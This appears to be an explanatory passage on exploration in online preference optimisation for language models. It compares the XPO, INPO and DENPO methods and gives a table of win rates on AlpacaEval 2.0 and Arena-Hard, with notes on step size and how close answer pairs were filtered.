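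One earlier remedy, XPO, pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model, and adds a term to the DPO loss that makes the reference model's answers less probable. This forces the policy to move away from what it could already do. Nan and colleagues instead train a second policy to find answers where the data collected so far give the least information about the main policy. They also add a term that stabilises the updates by keeping the main policy close to its recent answers. Their practical version, DENPO, approximates the computationally heavy search for the second policy.

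They ran each method three times on 20,000 prompts per round. The figures are average win rates after the third round, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a correction for length on AlpacaEval:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO, standard step size | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| INPO, eightfold step size | 30.2% | 17.7% |
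| DENPO, standard step size | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, eightfold step size | 58.3% | 55.1% |

DENPO was no better than INPO at the standard step size. Its advantage came from larger steps and a weaker KL penalty, settings that made INPO worse than the untrained model. Nan and colleagues' results combine exploration with the stabilising term, so they don't establish which was responsible. XPO, which also explores deliberately, did worse than plain INPO on both benchmarks.

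The methods also treated close pairs differently. INPO and XPO sampled eight or more answers per prompt and kept only the 70% of pairs whose scores from a separate reward model differed most. DENPO, which had the best result, compared two answers per prompt and trained on all the prompts, so it kept its close pairs. The reward model also supplied the labels, so no annotator had to choose between two nearly equal answers.
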